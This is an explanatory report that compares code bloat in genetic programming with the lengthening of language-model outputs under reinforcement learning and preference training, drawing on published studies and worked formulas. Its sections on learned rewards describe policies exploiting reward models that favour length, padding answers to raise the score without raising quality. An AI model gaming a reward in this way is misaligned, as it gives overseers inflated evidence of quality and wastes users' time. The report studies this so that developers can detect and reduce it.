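# Output-length growth in reinforcement learning of language models, compared with code bloat in genetic programming

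## What is code bloat, and what grows when language models are trained by reinforcement?

Genetic programming produces computer programs by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate programs, scores them on a task, and breeds the better ones together over many generations. In the early 1990s researchers noticed that the programs tended to grow, often without getting any better at the task. They called this growth bloat, and have been proposing explanations and remedies ever since.

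Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, show a similar-looking pattern. Developers train many of them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. During this training, the answers often get longer, and so does the chain of thought that some models write before answering. Some of the extra length helps with hard problems, but researchers disagree about how much of it does. The older work on bloat offers detailed hypotheses about why a search guided by a score might produce length that doesn't improve the score.

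### The genetic programming loop

In genetic programming, the computer begins with a population of random programs, normally at least 500. It runs each program on a set of test inputs and compares the results with the desired ones to calculate a score, called the program's fitness. It then selects parents, with a probability that depends on fitness, and makes new programs from them. A run typically lasts between ten and fifty generations. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) gives the procedure in seven lines of pseudocode.

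The most common selection method is the tournament, in which the computer draws a few programs at random and the fittest becomes a parent. Only the ranking counts, so a program that is slightly better than its rivals wins as surely as one that is far better.

Most systems store a program as a tree. The leaves hold variables and constants, and the internal nodes hold operations such as addition. Crossover takes two parents, picks a random node in each, and replaces the branch below the first node with a copy of the branch below the second. Mutation replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. Crossover traditionally produces about 90% of the children. The tree below computes x × x + 0 × (y − 3).

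```
          +
        /   \
       *     *
      / \   / \
     x   x 0   -
              / \
             y   3
```

This program has nine nodes and returns the square of x, which three nodes could do. The branch y − 3 runs, but the program multiplies its result by zero. Crossover could replace that branch with one of five nodes or five hundred without changing the program's output, and hence its fitness. Genetic programmers call such a branch inactive code or an intron, a term from biology.

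The zero differs because replacing it with a 1 changes the output. *Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008), a doctoral thesis that surveys the subject, calls code inviable if no change to it can affect fitness, and unoptimised if it is currently redundant but still sensitive to changes.

### Bloat and its proposed causes

In a typical genetic programming run, the average program size stays roughly level for some generations and then climbs quickly, usually with no matching rise in fitness. Poli and colleagues define bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". They also warn that not all growth is bloat. Runs usually start from small random programs, which may be too small to handle all the test cases, so solving the problem can require some growth. This happens often when the task is to find a formula that fits a set of data points.

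The definition therefore depends on how both size and fitness change, so a large program is not necessarily bloated. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) similarly describes bloat as size that keeps increasing after gains in training fitness have levelled off. It also gives a reason to worry about bloat beyond the cost of computing: larger programs widen the range of formulas the search can choose from, which may make it easier to fit noise in the data.

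Five explanations of bloat matter for the comparison with language models. Poli and colleagues describe four, and Silva's survey adds a fifth, hitchhiking, which Tackett proposed.

- Protection, also known as replication accuracy: crossover usually damages a program, so programs padded with inactive code, where a cut does no harm, leave more offspring that work as well as their parents.
- Removal bias: inactive branches tend to be small, so when crossover cuts one out and inserts a branch of average size, the child is bigger than its parent and just as fit.
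- Search-space volume: above a certain size the distribution of fitness hardly varies with size, and since there are many more long programs than short ones, the search drifts towards long programs.
- Crossover bias: repeated crossover leaves the average size alone but produces a glut of tiny programs that cannot solve the problem, and selection pushes the average up by discarding them.
- Hitchhiking: useless code spreads because it happens to sit next to useful code, and selection favours the two together.

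These explanations overlap. Poli and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the field still had no single accepted theory, although any theory must agree with an exact equation linking changes in average size to selection. Silva points out that all the explanations depend on selection for fitness. In experiments by Tackett and others, bloat disappeared when parents were chosen at random. Crossover and mutation still shuffled code in those runs, so the shuffling cannot be the whole cause.

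The search-space explanation is the most general. Langdon, Soule, Poli and Foster tested the protection theory in experiments and found it incomplete. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape* they suggested that bloat comes mainly from the way fitness is distributed among possible programs. They argued that, without some bias against it, bloat is in general inherent in any search technique that uses a variable-length representation. A language model's responses also vary in length, and reinforcement learning is at least loosely a search for responses that score well. If the argument holds that generally, language models' responses should also tend to get somewhat longer during this training.

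### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The computer draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a sequence of decisions. The state at each step is the question plus the tokens already generated, and the policy is the model's distribution over the next token. Generation stops when the computer draws an end-of-text token or the response reaches its token limit.

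Length is thus a by-product of many small choices. If the chance of drawing the end-of-text token were 1 in 500 at every step, the average response would be 500 tokens long, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be 1,000. In a real model that chance depends heavily on the context, but the example shows how a tiny change in the policy can double the average length.

During training the computer samples complete responses, known as rollouts, and a scoring procedure gives each a reward. The training algorithm then works out each rollout's advantage, meaning how much better it did than some baseline. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

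A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts reach the right answer and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to an irrelevant remark. If all 16 rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy.

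The reward can come from different sources, and the source can affect output length. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. If the judgements favour long answers or the reward model scores them higher, the policy will learn to produce them. To try to prevent this, DeepSeek made sure that the preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the 66,000 pairs it used to train a reward model for helpfulness.

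Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of paired judgements without a separate reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and samples no rollouts during training, so it is closely related to reinforcement learning but not an instance of it. If the judgements favour longer responses, the model can still learn to produce them.

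For mathematics and programming, developers can often use a verifiable reward instead. A program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or it runs the model's code against a set of tests. This reward has no term for length and doesn't rely on a learned model that might score answers higher for being longer, so any growth in length needs another explanation. Longer reasoning may raise the chance of a correct answer, the update rule may favour length, or the search may drift in the way Langdon and his co-authors described.

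*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of model-written code, suggests a plausible source of verbosity in each kind of reinforcement learning: reward models that favour length, and a bias in the GRPO objective. It notes that the studies behind these suggestions did not examine code quality directly.

### The lengthening of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The current debate began with an observation from the verifiable setting, in DeepSeek's January 2025 description of a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained a base model with 671 billion parameters directly with reinforcement learning, skipping the usual stage of imitating worked examples. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the designated tags. DeepSeek used no reward model for these reasoning tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit such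 models in large-scale training.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, so the 10,400-step run produced more than five million responses. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average length of its responses to the training questions also rose steadily, and DeepSeek described the reasoning as running from "hundreds to thousands of tokens". At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and performance jumped.

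DeepSeek interpreted the curve as the model learning to use more thinking time. The longer responses contained more checking, reconsideration and alternative approaches, and at one point in training the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. The company conceded that DeepSeek-R1, the model's more polished successor, still reasoned excessively on some simple questions.

The run as a whole was not bloat by the Field Guide's definition, since a fivefold rise in accuracy is a significant return. The jump at step 8,200 also fits the idea that some responses had been hitting the length limit before reaching an answer. But the evidence is limited, because DeepSeek measured accuracy on AIME problems but length on the training questions. Without a comparison run at fixed length, we also can't tell how much of the improvement needed the extra tokens, so useful growth and bloat could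 easily have happened together.

Liu and colleagues questioned DeepSeek's reading. They gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model DeepSeek had started from and found that it already produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including "Aha" and "wait", before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but the reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. They argued that part of the growth may come from the GRPO objective, which in their analysis lengthens wrong answers in particular. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, went further and attributed the verbosity of reasoning models to the way training minimises its loss when answers are wrong, rather than to deeper reasoning. The lengthening itself is not in doubt, since other groups, as Liu and colleagues note, reproduced it with various algorithms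 and implementations.

### What corresponds to what

Researchers on bloat and researchers on language models seldom cite each other, and the terms they share can mislead. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025), for instance, reports bloat in code that a language model writes inside an evolutionary loop. The code grew excessively when the researchers switched off their bloat controls, but with the controls on it came out at around 50 lines and its score improved faster. Because this is program evolution with a language model supplying the new code, it doesn't show what happens to a model's own responses under reinforcement learning. Most of the pairings in the following table are this report's own comparisons, and neither literature has established them.

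| Genetic programming | Reinforcement learning of a language model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Response | Good: both vary in size, and a score judges the whole |
| Fitness | Reward | Good |
| Size in tree nodes | Number of tokens | Good |
| Crossover | Gradient update | Loose: crossover cuts at random, while an update follows the reward |
| Population of programs | One policy that generates responses | Weak |

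The comparison is weakest in the last row. When a long program wins its tournament, crossover copies pieces of it, including inactive branches, into the next generation. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses a long, highly rewarded response to adjust the weights, which makes similar text slightly more likely, and then discards the response. Since the same weights answer every question, a tendency toward long responses that helps on hard problems could spread to easy ones, where it never helped. Genetic programming has no close equivalent, because a population normally evolves to solve one problem.

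Removal bias and crossover bias depend on cutting and pasting branches, so neither has an obvious mechanism in a language model. The protection explanation requires some disturbance that damages responses unless they contain padding, and it is unclear what that would be. The search-space explanation requires only a score and responses of variable length. Hitchhiking perhaps has the most direct counterpart, because GRPO gives every token in a successful response the same credit.

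## How can useful growth be told from bloat?

Poli and colleagues define bloat as growth without a significant return in fitness, but this definition doesn't specify what counts as significant. It is also hard to apply when length and score rise together but only some of the growth was needed, as may have happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Researchers in both fields have tried to measure the difference between useful growth and bloat, but several of the obvious measurements are easy to misread.

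### A ratio of growth to gain

Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, proposed a number for bloat. Earlier experiments had shown that curing a system of bloat did not necessarily stop it from overfitting, so they wanted to measure the two separately. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, describe the measure as relating growth in average program length to improvement in average fitness, both counted from generation zero, when bloat is nil by assumption. With L for average length and E for average error, the ratio at generation g is

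bloat(g) = [(L_g − L_0) / L_0] ÷ [(E_0 − E_g) / E_0]

If the programs double in length while their error halves, the ratio of proportional length growth to proportional error reduction is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If the same growth reduces error by only 5%, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

The same arithmetic works on a language model's training curve, with a rising score in place of a falling error. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO and a verifiable reward on sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems. Responses from one model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations. The researchers write that its performance more than tripled over the same period, but their results table shows average accuracy rising from 11.3% to 29.2%, a factor of 2.6. Length grew by about 300% and accuracy, using the table's averages, by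 158%, a ratio of roughly 1.9. If the score exactly tripled, the ratio would be 1.5.

The ratio of 1.9 is hard to interpret because it depends on counting right answers rather than wrong ones. The original formula uses error. DeepSeek-Math-7B's wrong answers fell from 88.7% to 70.8%, a reduction of a fifth, which gives a ratio of about 15 for the same run.

The ratio also depends on where a model starts. Mistral-7B had the largest proportional gain of the ten models, from 5.3% to 18.6%. Qwen-2.5-32B gained more percentage points, from 45.9% to 61.9%, but its proportional gain was only 35%. If both had doubled their output length, the ratio would have been 0.4 for Mistral-7B and 2.9 for Qwen-2.5-32B. Yet Mistral-7B's growth was the least healthy in the study, for reasons the ratio doesn't measure.

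A ratio over a whole run also doesn't show when the growth happened. A model could make all its gains while its outputs doubled in length, then double their length again without improving, and end with the same ratio as a model that improved steadily throughout. Genetic programmers can avoid this problem by plotting fitness against average program length rather than against time, as Silva (2011) did in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*. Bloat appears on such a plot as a stretch where programs keep getting longer but fitness barely changes. Silva used the plots to compare the fitness that sixteen variants of genetic programming reached at a given length on a drug-absorption problem. Some of the most useful evidence on language models comes from the same kind of plot.

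Even when the curve is steep, however, something other than the growth may have produced the gain. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 37.2% to 59.5%, one of the largest gains in points, but was the only one of the ten models without a notable increase in length. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) describes a form of genetic programming that accepts a new program only if its fitness is strictly better than the current one's. Every increase in size then comes with an improvement, but some of the added code may still be useless.

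### Rollouts that never finish

Average length can also rise because more responses fail to stop. A model stuck in a loop, for instance, writes until it reaches the token limit. To detect this, Zeng and colleagues tracked the clip ratio, which is the share of responses that the limit cuts off, and the average stopped length, which is the mean length of the responses that end on their own.

Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens and every response that finishes takes 1,000. If 5% of responses hit the limit, the average length is 1,350 tokens. If 15% hit it, the average rises by about 50%, to 2,050, even though the responses that finish still take 1,000.

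For most of the ten models, the clip ratio stayed below 5% while the stopped length climbed steadily, so responses that hit the length limit cannot account for the growth. Mistral-7B had a high clip ratio, and its stopped length fluctuated. The researchers read its responses and found gibberish in a mixture of languages, which could not have been detected from the average length alone. The output can't all have been gibberish, since the trained model also solved 75% of a set of grade-school problems.

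In other runs in the study, responses grew longer but accuracy did not improve. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on problems too hard for it, the model rarely earned a reward and its responses became much longer. When the researchers added a penalty of −1 for failing to put the answer in the required format, Llama-3.1-8B's responses lengthened quickly early in training, and the training eventually collapsed. These are fairly clear cases of bloat, though they look more like a breakdown of training than the slow padding that genetic programmers usually mean by the word.

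The two diagnostics are good at finding broken runs but much worse at finding waste in healthy ones, because a response can stop by itself after 5,000 tokens even if 4,000 of them did nothing. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label four kinds of behaviour in the responses, including verification and backtracking. In Mistral-Small-24B, those two rose from almost nothing to about half of responses as length grew. In Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B, the behaviours were common from the start and hardly changed, while length still increased slowly. The labels show what kind of text the extra tokens contain, but not whether the model needed it, since checking a correct answer for the fourth time also counts as verification.

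### Long answers and hard problems

One test is to sort a model's answers by length and see whether the long ones are better. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for four reasoning models in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. They sampled three answers from each model to each of 150 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems at five levels of difficulty, then divided each model's 450 answers into tenths by length. These are some of the results for two of the models.

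| Tenth of answers | DeepSeek-R1, mean words | DeepSeek-R1, accuracy | Qwen3-Thinking, mean words | Qwen3-Thinking, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
| 2nd | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
| 4th | 322 | 93.3% | 1,674 | 77.8% |
| 7th | 758 | 84.4% | 2,901 | 71.1% |
| 9th | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| Longest | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaks at 93.3% and falls to 44.4% in the longest tenth of its answers. A smaller distilled model, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output, drops further, from 91.1% to 24.4%. Qwen3-Thinking declines and then recovers to 84.4%. Each tenth contains only 45 answers, so differences of about ten points could easily be noise, but R1's fall of nearly fifty points is too large to be noise.

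We can't conclude that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning makes it wrong, because the tenths mix answers to different problems, and hard problems tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones. A hypothetical model might answer easy problems in 300 tokens and get 95% of them right. On hard problems, it might get 30% right when it writes 2,000 tokens and 45% when it writes 5,000. Longer reasoning helps this model on the only problems where its length varies. But if we pool the answers and sort them by length, accuracy drops sharply after the shortest ones, which could be misread as a reason to make the model write less.

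Zhai and colleagues' data suggest that difficulty has a large effect on length. In a separate test that cut correct traces short, DeepSeek-R1 needed on average its first 1.6 steps to solve the easiest problems and its first 19 to solve the hardest. They cautiously interpret the falling curve to mean that an unusually long trace from DeepSeek-R1 is a sign that the model is struggling. A long trace is a much weaker sign of this for Qwen3-Thinking, which writes at length about nearly everything.

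The limit on answer length may also explain part of the contrast. The researchers capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and mathematical text usually takes well over one token per word, so the cap probably cut off some of DeepSeek-R1's longest answers. Qwen3-Thinking's longest tenth of answers averages 8,898 words, which should not fit under that cap. Either the cap did not apply to that model's reasoning or the lengths are not really in words. If the cap cut off one model's answers and not the other's, part of the gap between their longest tenths is an artefact of the cap.

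### Comparing answers to the same problem

Comparing answers to the same problem removes differences in difficulty, and GRPO makes this easy because it samples a group of answers to each problem. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, computed the correlation between length and correctness within each group, then averaged it over the groups. Early in training the correlation was negative, meaning that shorter answers to the same problem were more often right. It moved towards zero as they trained the models with length penalties.

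They propose defining a policy as overthinking if the correlation is negative and underthinking if it is positive. When a policy is overthinking, there is probably something to cut. The sign of the correlation is much better evidence than the pooled tenths, and a developer can calculate it during training with almost no extra compute.

A remaining confound is that errors can cause long outputs. A model that makes a mistake in the third line of a rollout may spend thousands of tokens trying to reconcile results that don't fit, and then give a wrong answer. Cutting that rollout short would have saved tokens without making the answer right, and training the model to write less might also eliminate the cases where a long attempt succeeds. To rule out this confound, the researcher has to set the output length instead of letting the model choose it.

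The most direct way to tell useful growth from bloat is to test one model on the same problems under different token limits. Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard mathematical benchmarks, and accuracy rose each time they raised the limit. They therefore caution against methods that simply stop the model early, because the later steps often still contain useful work.

The long answers may still be bloated despite this result, because the models had learned to write long answers and had no chance to adapt to the token limit. If a model always puts its conclusion at the end, cutting the answer short removes the conclusion, however padded the rest is. A test with a token limit measures how many tokens the current policy needs, which may be many more than the problem needs.

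### Training the same model to different lengths

To find out how long a response the problem needs, researchers have to let the model learn to work at a different length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of the same base models, some with no length penalty and the rest with penalties of varying strength. Within each setting, they changed only the method and strength of length control, and every run had the same training data, number of steps and limit of about 16,000 tokens per response. They then plotted accuracy against average length, with one point for each trained model, much like the plots Silva used for evolved programs.

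The points often form a hump, with accuracy rising with length, peaking, and then levelling off or declining. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. The best version trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% and used about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without one scored 19.5% and used over 12,000. The hump also appeared in a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four mathematics benchmarks and, after separate training on programming problems, on two programming benchmarks.

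This pattern did not appear everywhere. For Qwen3-1.7B, the run without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised run, so that experiment gives no evidence that the extra length was waste. The 24.7% figure is also probably slightly too high, because it is the best of several noisy results, from different penalty settings on an exam of only 30 problems. Equal numbers of training steps may not bring every run equally close to its final accuracy, so the unpenalised model might have caught up with more training. Still, the pattern recurs across enough models and benchmarks that chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

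Nohara and colleagues also looked at why the longest versions did worse, and their findings complicate the idea of bloat. They sampled many answers to each problem and found the most common one, which they call the mode. As average length increased, the mode was correct on more and more problems, even where individual answers had become so scattered that their accuracy had stopped rising or begun to fall.

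A model can have lower accuracy than another even though its most common answer is correct on more problems. Suppose two models each answer two problems ten times. The model that writes shorter answers gets the first problem right nine times. It gets the second right four times, but five of its other answers agree on the same wrong result. Its accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65%, and its most common answer is correct only on the first problem. The model that writes longer answers gets each problem right six times, so its accuracy is 60%, but its most common answer is correct on both.

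Whether the second model's extra length is bloat therefore depends on how it will be used. Someone who takes a single answer gets a longer response and a worse result, while someone who samples ten answers and takes a majority vote gets some benefit from the extra length. Training with a verifiable reward scores answers one at a time, so the extra length brought no benefit by the measure used in training.

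Wang and colleagues' retraining experiments help explain the result they got with token limits. They trained the same two Qwen3 models further with plain GRPO, with methods that add length penalties to the reward, and with their own method, Implicit Compression Regularization (ICR), which gives extra weight to the shortest correct rollout in each group. The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

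| Further training of Qwen3-8B | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,250 | 68.9% |
| GRPO | 5,998 | 70.6% |
| ICR | 5,133 | 71.7% |
| GRPO with a penalty relative to the group's lengths | 3,967 | 64.4% |
| ICR with a penalty relative to a fixed budget | 3,838 | 68.4% |

Lowering the output limit on Qwen3-8B reduced its accuracy because it cut off the end of the model's reasoning. Retraining the model with ICR taught it to reach its answers sooner, so its outputs became 45% shorter and its accuracy went up.

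Plain GRPO also shortened the responses, by about a third, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen them, though Qwen3-8B was a reasoning model that already produced long responses before this training. The drop under GRPO also means that some of ICR's improvement over the original model came from further training of any kind. GRPO is therefore the fairer baseline, and compared with it, ICR used 14% fewer tokens and gained about one point. The result was similar for Qwen3-4B, where ICR used 17% fewer tokens than GRPO and gained nearly two points.

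### A working test

In principle, it is easy to check an evolved program for excess. In the earlier example, six of the nine nodes were unnecessary. Dabhi and Chaudhary mention a bloat measure based on this idea, which subtracts the complexity of the target solution from that of the evolved one and so requires knowing the target. Nobody knows the shortest chain of thought from which a given model can reliably solve a given problem, and the token-limit experiments show why cutting up a single response doesn't reveal it. The nearest practical equivalent is to train the model to write less and see what it loses.

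That gives a test for the rest of the comparison: *growth is bloat for a given task if removing it, with retraining allowed, does not reduce accuracy.* The shorter model should be compared with one that had the same amount of training but no pressure to be brief, on problems that neither has trained on. By this test, roughly the second half of Qwen3-4B-Base's 12,000 tokens was bloat for single answers on the 2024 AIME. We can't yet tell whether DeepSeek-Math-7B's growth from 300 to 1,200 tokens was bloat, because Zeng and colleagues did not train a version of it to stay short.

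Whether extra length is useful depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the group-relative penalty, its answers to grade-school problems shrank from 1,799 tokens to 513, and accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.8%. On the 2024 AIME, the same training halved the length and lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 54.6%. Almost three quarters of the tokens were close to useless on the easy problems, but removing half of them on the hard problems seriously reduced accuracy, at least with that method.

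That last qualification limits what the test can prove. A cut that preserves accuracy shows that the removed tokens were unnecessary, but if accuracy falls, the fault may lie only in the method of cutting. Qwen3-8B lost four and a half points of accuracy when the group-relative penalty reduced its outputs to 3,967 tokens, but only half a point when ICR and a different penalty reduced them to 3,838. The first result alone would have suggested that the model needed more than 4,000 tokens to keep its accuracy, which is mostly wrong. Estimates of bloat from such experiments are therefore best read as minimums, and better training methods may well raise them.

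## Why do learned rewards and preference training favour longer answers?

Unlike a verifiable reward, a reward model usually scores longer responses higher, because it learns from people who choose the longer of two responses slightly more often than the shorter. This small preference can lead to a policy that writes twice as much.

### From annotators to the reward model

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that an annotator prefers response w to response l is

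P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), averaged over all the pairs in which annotators chose w over l. Any feature that helps to predict their choices will lower this loss. Suppose the score is the sum of a quality part q and a bonus b for each token, and write |y| for the number of tokens in y. The loss for one pair is then

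−log σ( q(w) − q(l) + b × (|w| − |l|) )

Training raises b, the weight on length, for each pair in which the preferred answer is longer, and lowers it when the preferred answer is shorter. If preferred answers are longer on average, a model that starts with zero weight on both quality and length will acquire a positive b. A real network has no separate length term, but it can still learn to reward length because length is much easier to detect than accuracy or helpfulness.

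In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets and found that the response labelled as better was the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs. Reward models trained on this data depended on length much more than one would expect from those percentages. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.55 to 0.72, depending on the dataset. The researchers also tracked the reward models during training and found that, on most pairs, the models never became confident about which response was better. When they did become confident, they usually scored the longer response higher, and this was also true of the pairs they got wrong.

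In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with human-rated conversations. Their baseline reward model picked the preferred response 86.8% of the time when that response was the longer of the two, but only 39.3% of the time when it was the shorter, which is worse than chance.

### From the reward model to the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. The policy that does this best has a known form:

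π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and the formula shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose 100 extra tokens add 0.1 to the reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that would raise the probability that an annotator chooses the longer of two otherwise equal responses from 50% to only 52.5%. But with β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the best policy multiplies the relative probability of the longer response by exp(2.5), or about 12. With β at 0.5, the factor is only 1.2. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, because annotators' slight preference for length produces a score that favours it every time, and the policy optimises that score.

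Singhal and colleagues measured the effect by training Llama-7B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual algorithm for this kind of training. Their datasets were WebGPT, which contains human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, which contains upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, which contains preferences generated by a language model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
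| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the fourth row, the researchers sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, responses of a given length scored about the same after training as before, so almost all of the reward gain came from the policy's shift to longer responses. Length appears to explain less of the gain on Stack, but the starting responses there were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing longer ones.

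For the last row, they discarded the reward model and rewarded responses only for coming close to a target length, which was longer than the starting average. This did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. The judges were language models simulating human preferences. They may also favour length, so the result could partly reflect a bias they share with the reward model.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers also sampled eight responses from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length had changed what the model wrote as well as how much. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL term discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

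### Length growth in newer models

These experiments used a small model from 2023, but the problem persists with newer models and reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and a recent open reward model to train Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Its average response on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. They then repeated the training, multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer relative to its group. The score reached 92.8, with an average length of 1,178 tokens. By the test in the previous section, practically all of the growth was bloat, at least on this benchmark.

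For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the effect of plain GRPO depended heavily on the benchmark. It raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, from 40.1 to 33.9 as its responses there grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

Learned rewards don't always lengthen responses this much. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, used the same reward model on Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash and found that responses grew by only about 10%. Their token counts include the reasoning trace, which already ran to thousands of tokens in both models, so a large increase in the visible answer might barely change the total.

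An experiment that measured reasoning traces and answers separately supports this reading. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a mixture of mathematics, science and open-ended chat. This Tencent team is different from the group behind *SimpleRL-Zoo*. A checker marked the mathematics and science, and a generative reward model scored the chat answers from −5 to 5. On the chat prompts, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning traces stayed about the same length. If longer thinking had been earning the reward, the traces should have grown too.

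The team responded with two length penalties. One rises once the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning trace, and the other applies to any answer longer than 1,024 tokens. With both penalties, the trace and the answer grew together, and the answers ended up shorter than without them. But when the researchers trained on chat prompts alone, with the penalties still on, both parts began to grow abnormally after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. The first penalty may have allowed this growth, since a policy can avoid it by padding both parts.

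### Direct preference optimisation

Since DPO has no separate reward model, there might seem to be nothing for the policy to exploit. But the method defines a reward implicitly, from how much more probable the trained model makes a response than the frozen copy does:

r(y) = β × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] = β × Σ_t log[π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)]

The sum runs over the tokens y_t of the response, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss. Every reward is zero at the start, when the two models are identical. If training then makes every token in a response 1% more probable, each token adds about 0.01 to the sum, so a 100-token response totals about 1 and a 500-token response about 5. When the preferred response is the longer one, training can separate the pair by making text in that response's style slightly more probable. Pairs in which the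 rejected response is longer have the opposite effect, but they are usually less common.

This argument alone predicts only a modest drift, but Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found a large one in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7; in the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the data. Lower values of β gave longer answers, as the formula for the best policy suggests.

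Park and colleagues attribute the growth to extrapolation. The implicit reward hardly varied with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own outputs. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the log-ratio at each step, averaged over a policy's own outputs, cannot be negative. The total therefore tends to rise with length in any policy that has moved away from its starting point. The doubling in answer length is more convincing evidence.

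DPO doesn't make every model's responses longer. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the responses became 3% shorter. They had sampled the training pairs from the same model, so it had to extrapolate less, which fits Park and colleagues' account. But the model was already wordy before DPO, which may have mattered as much.

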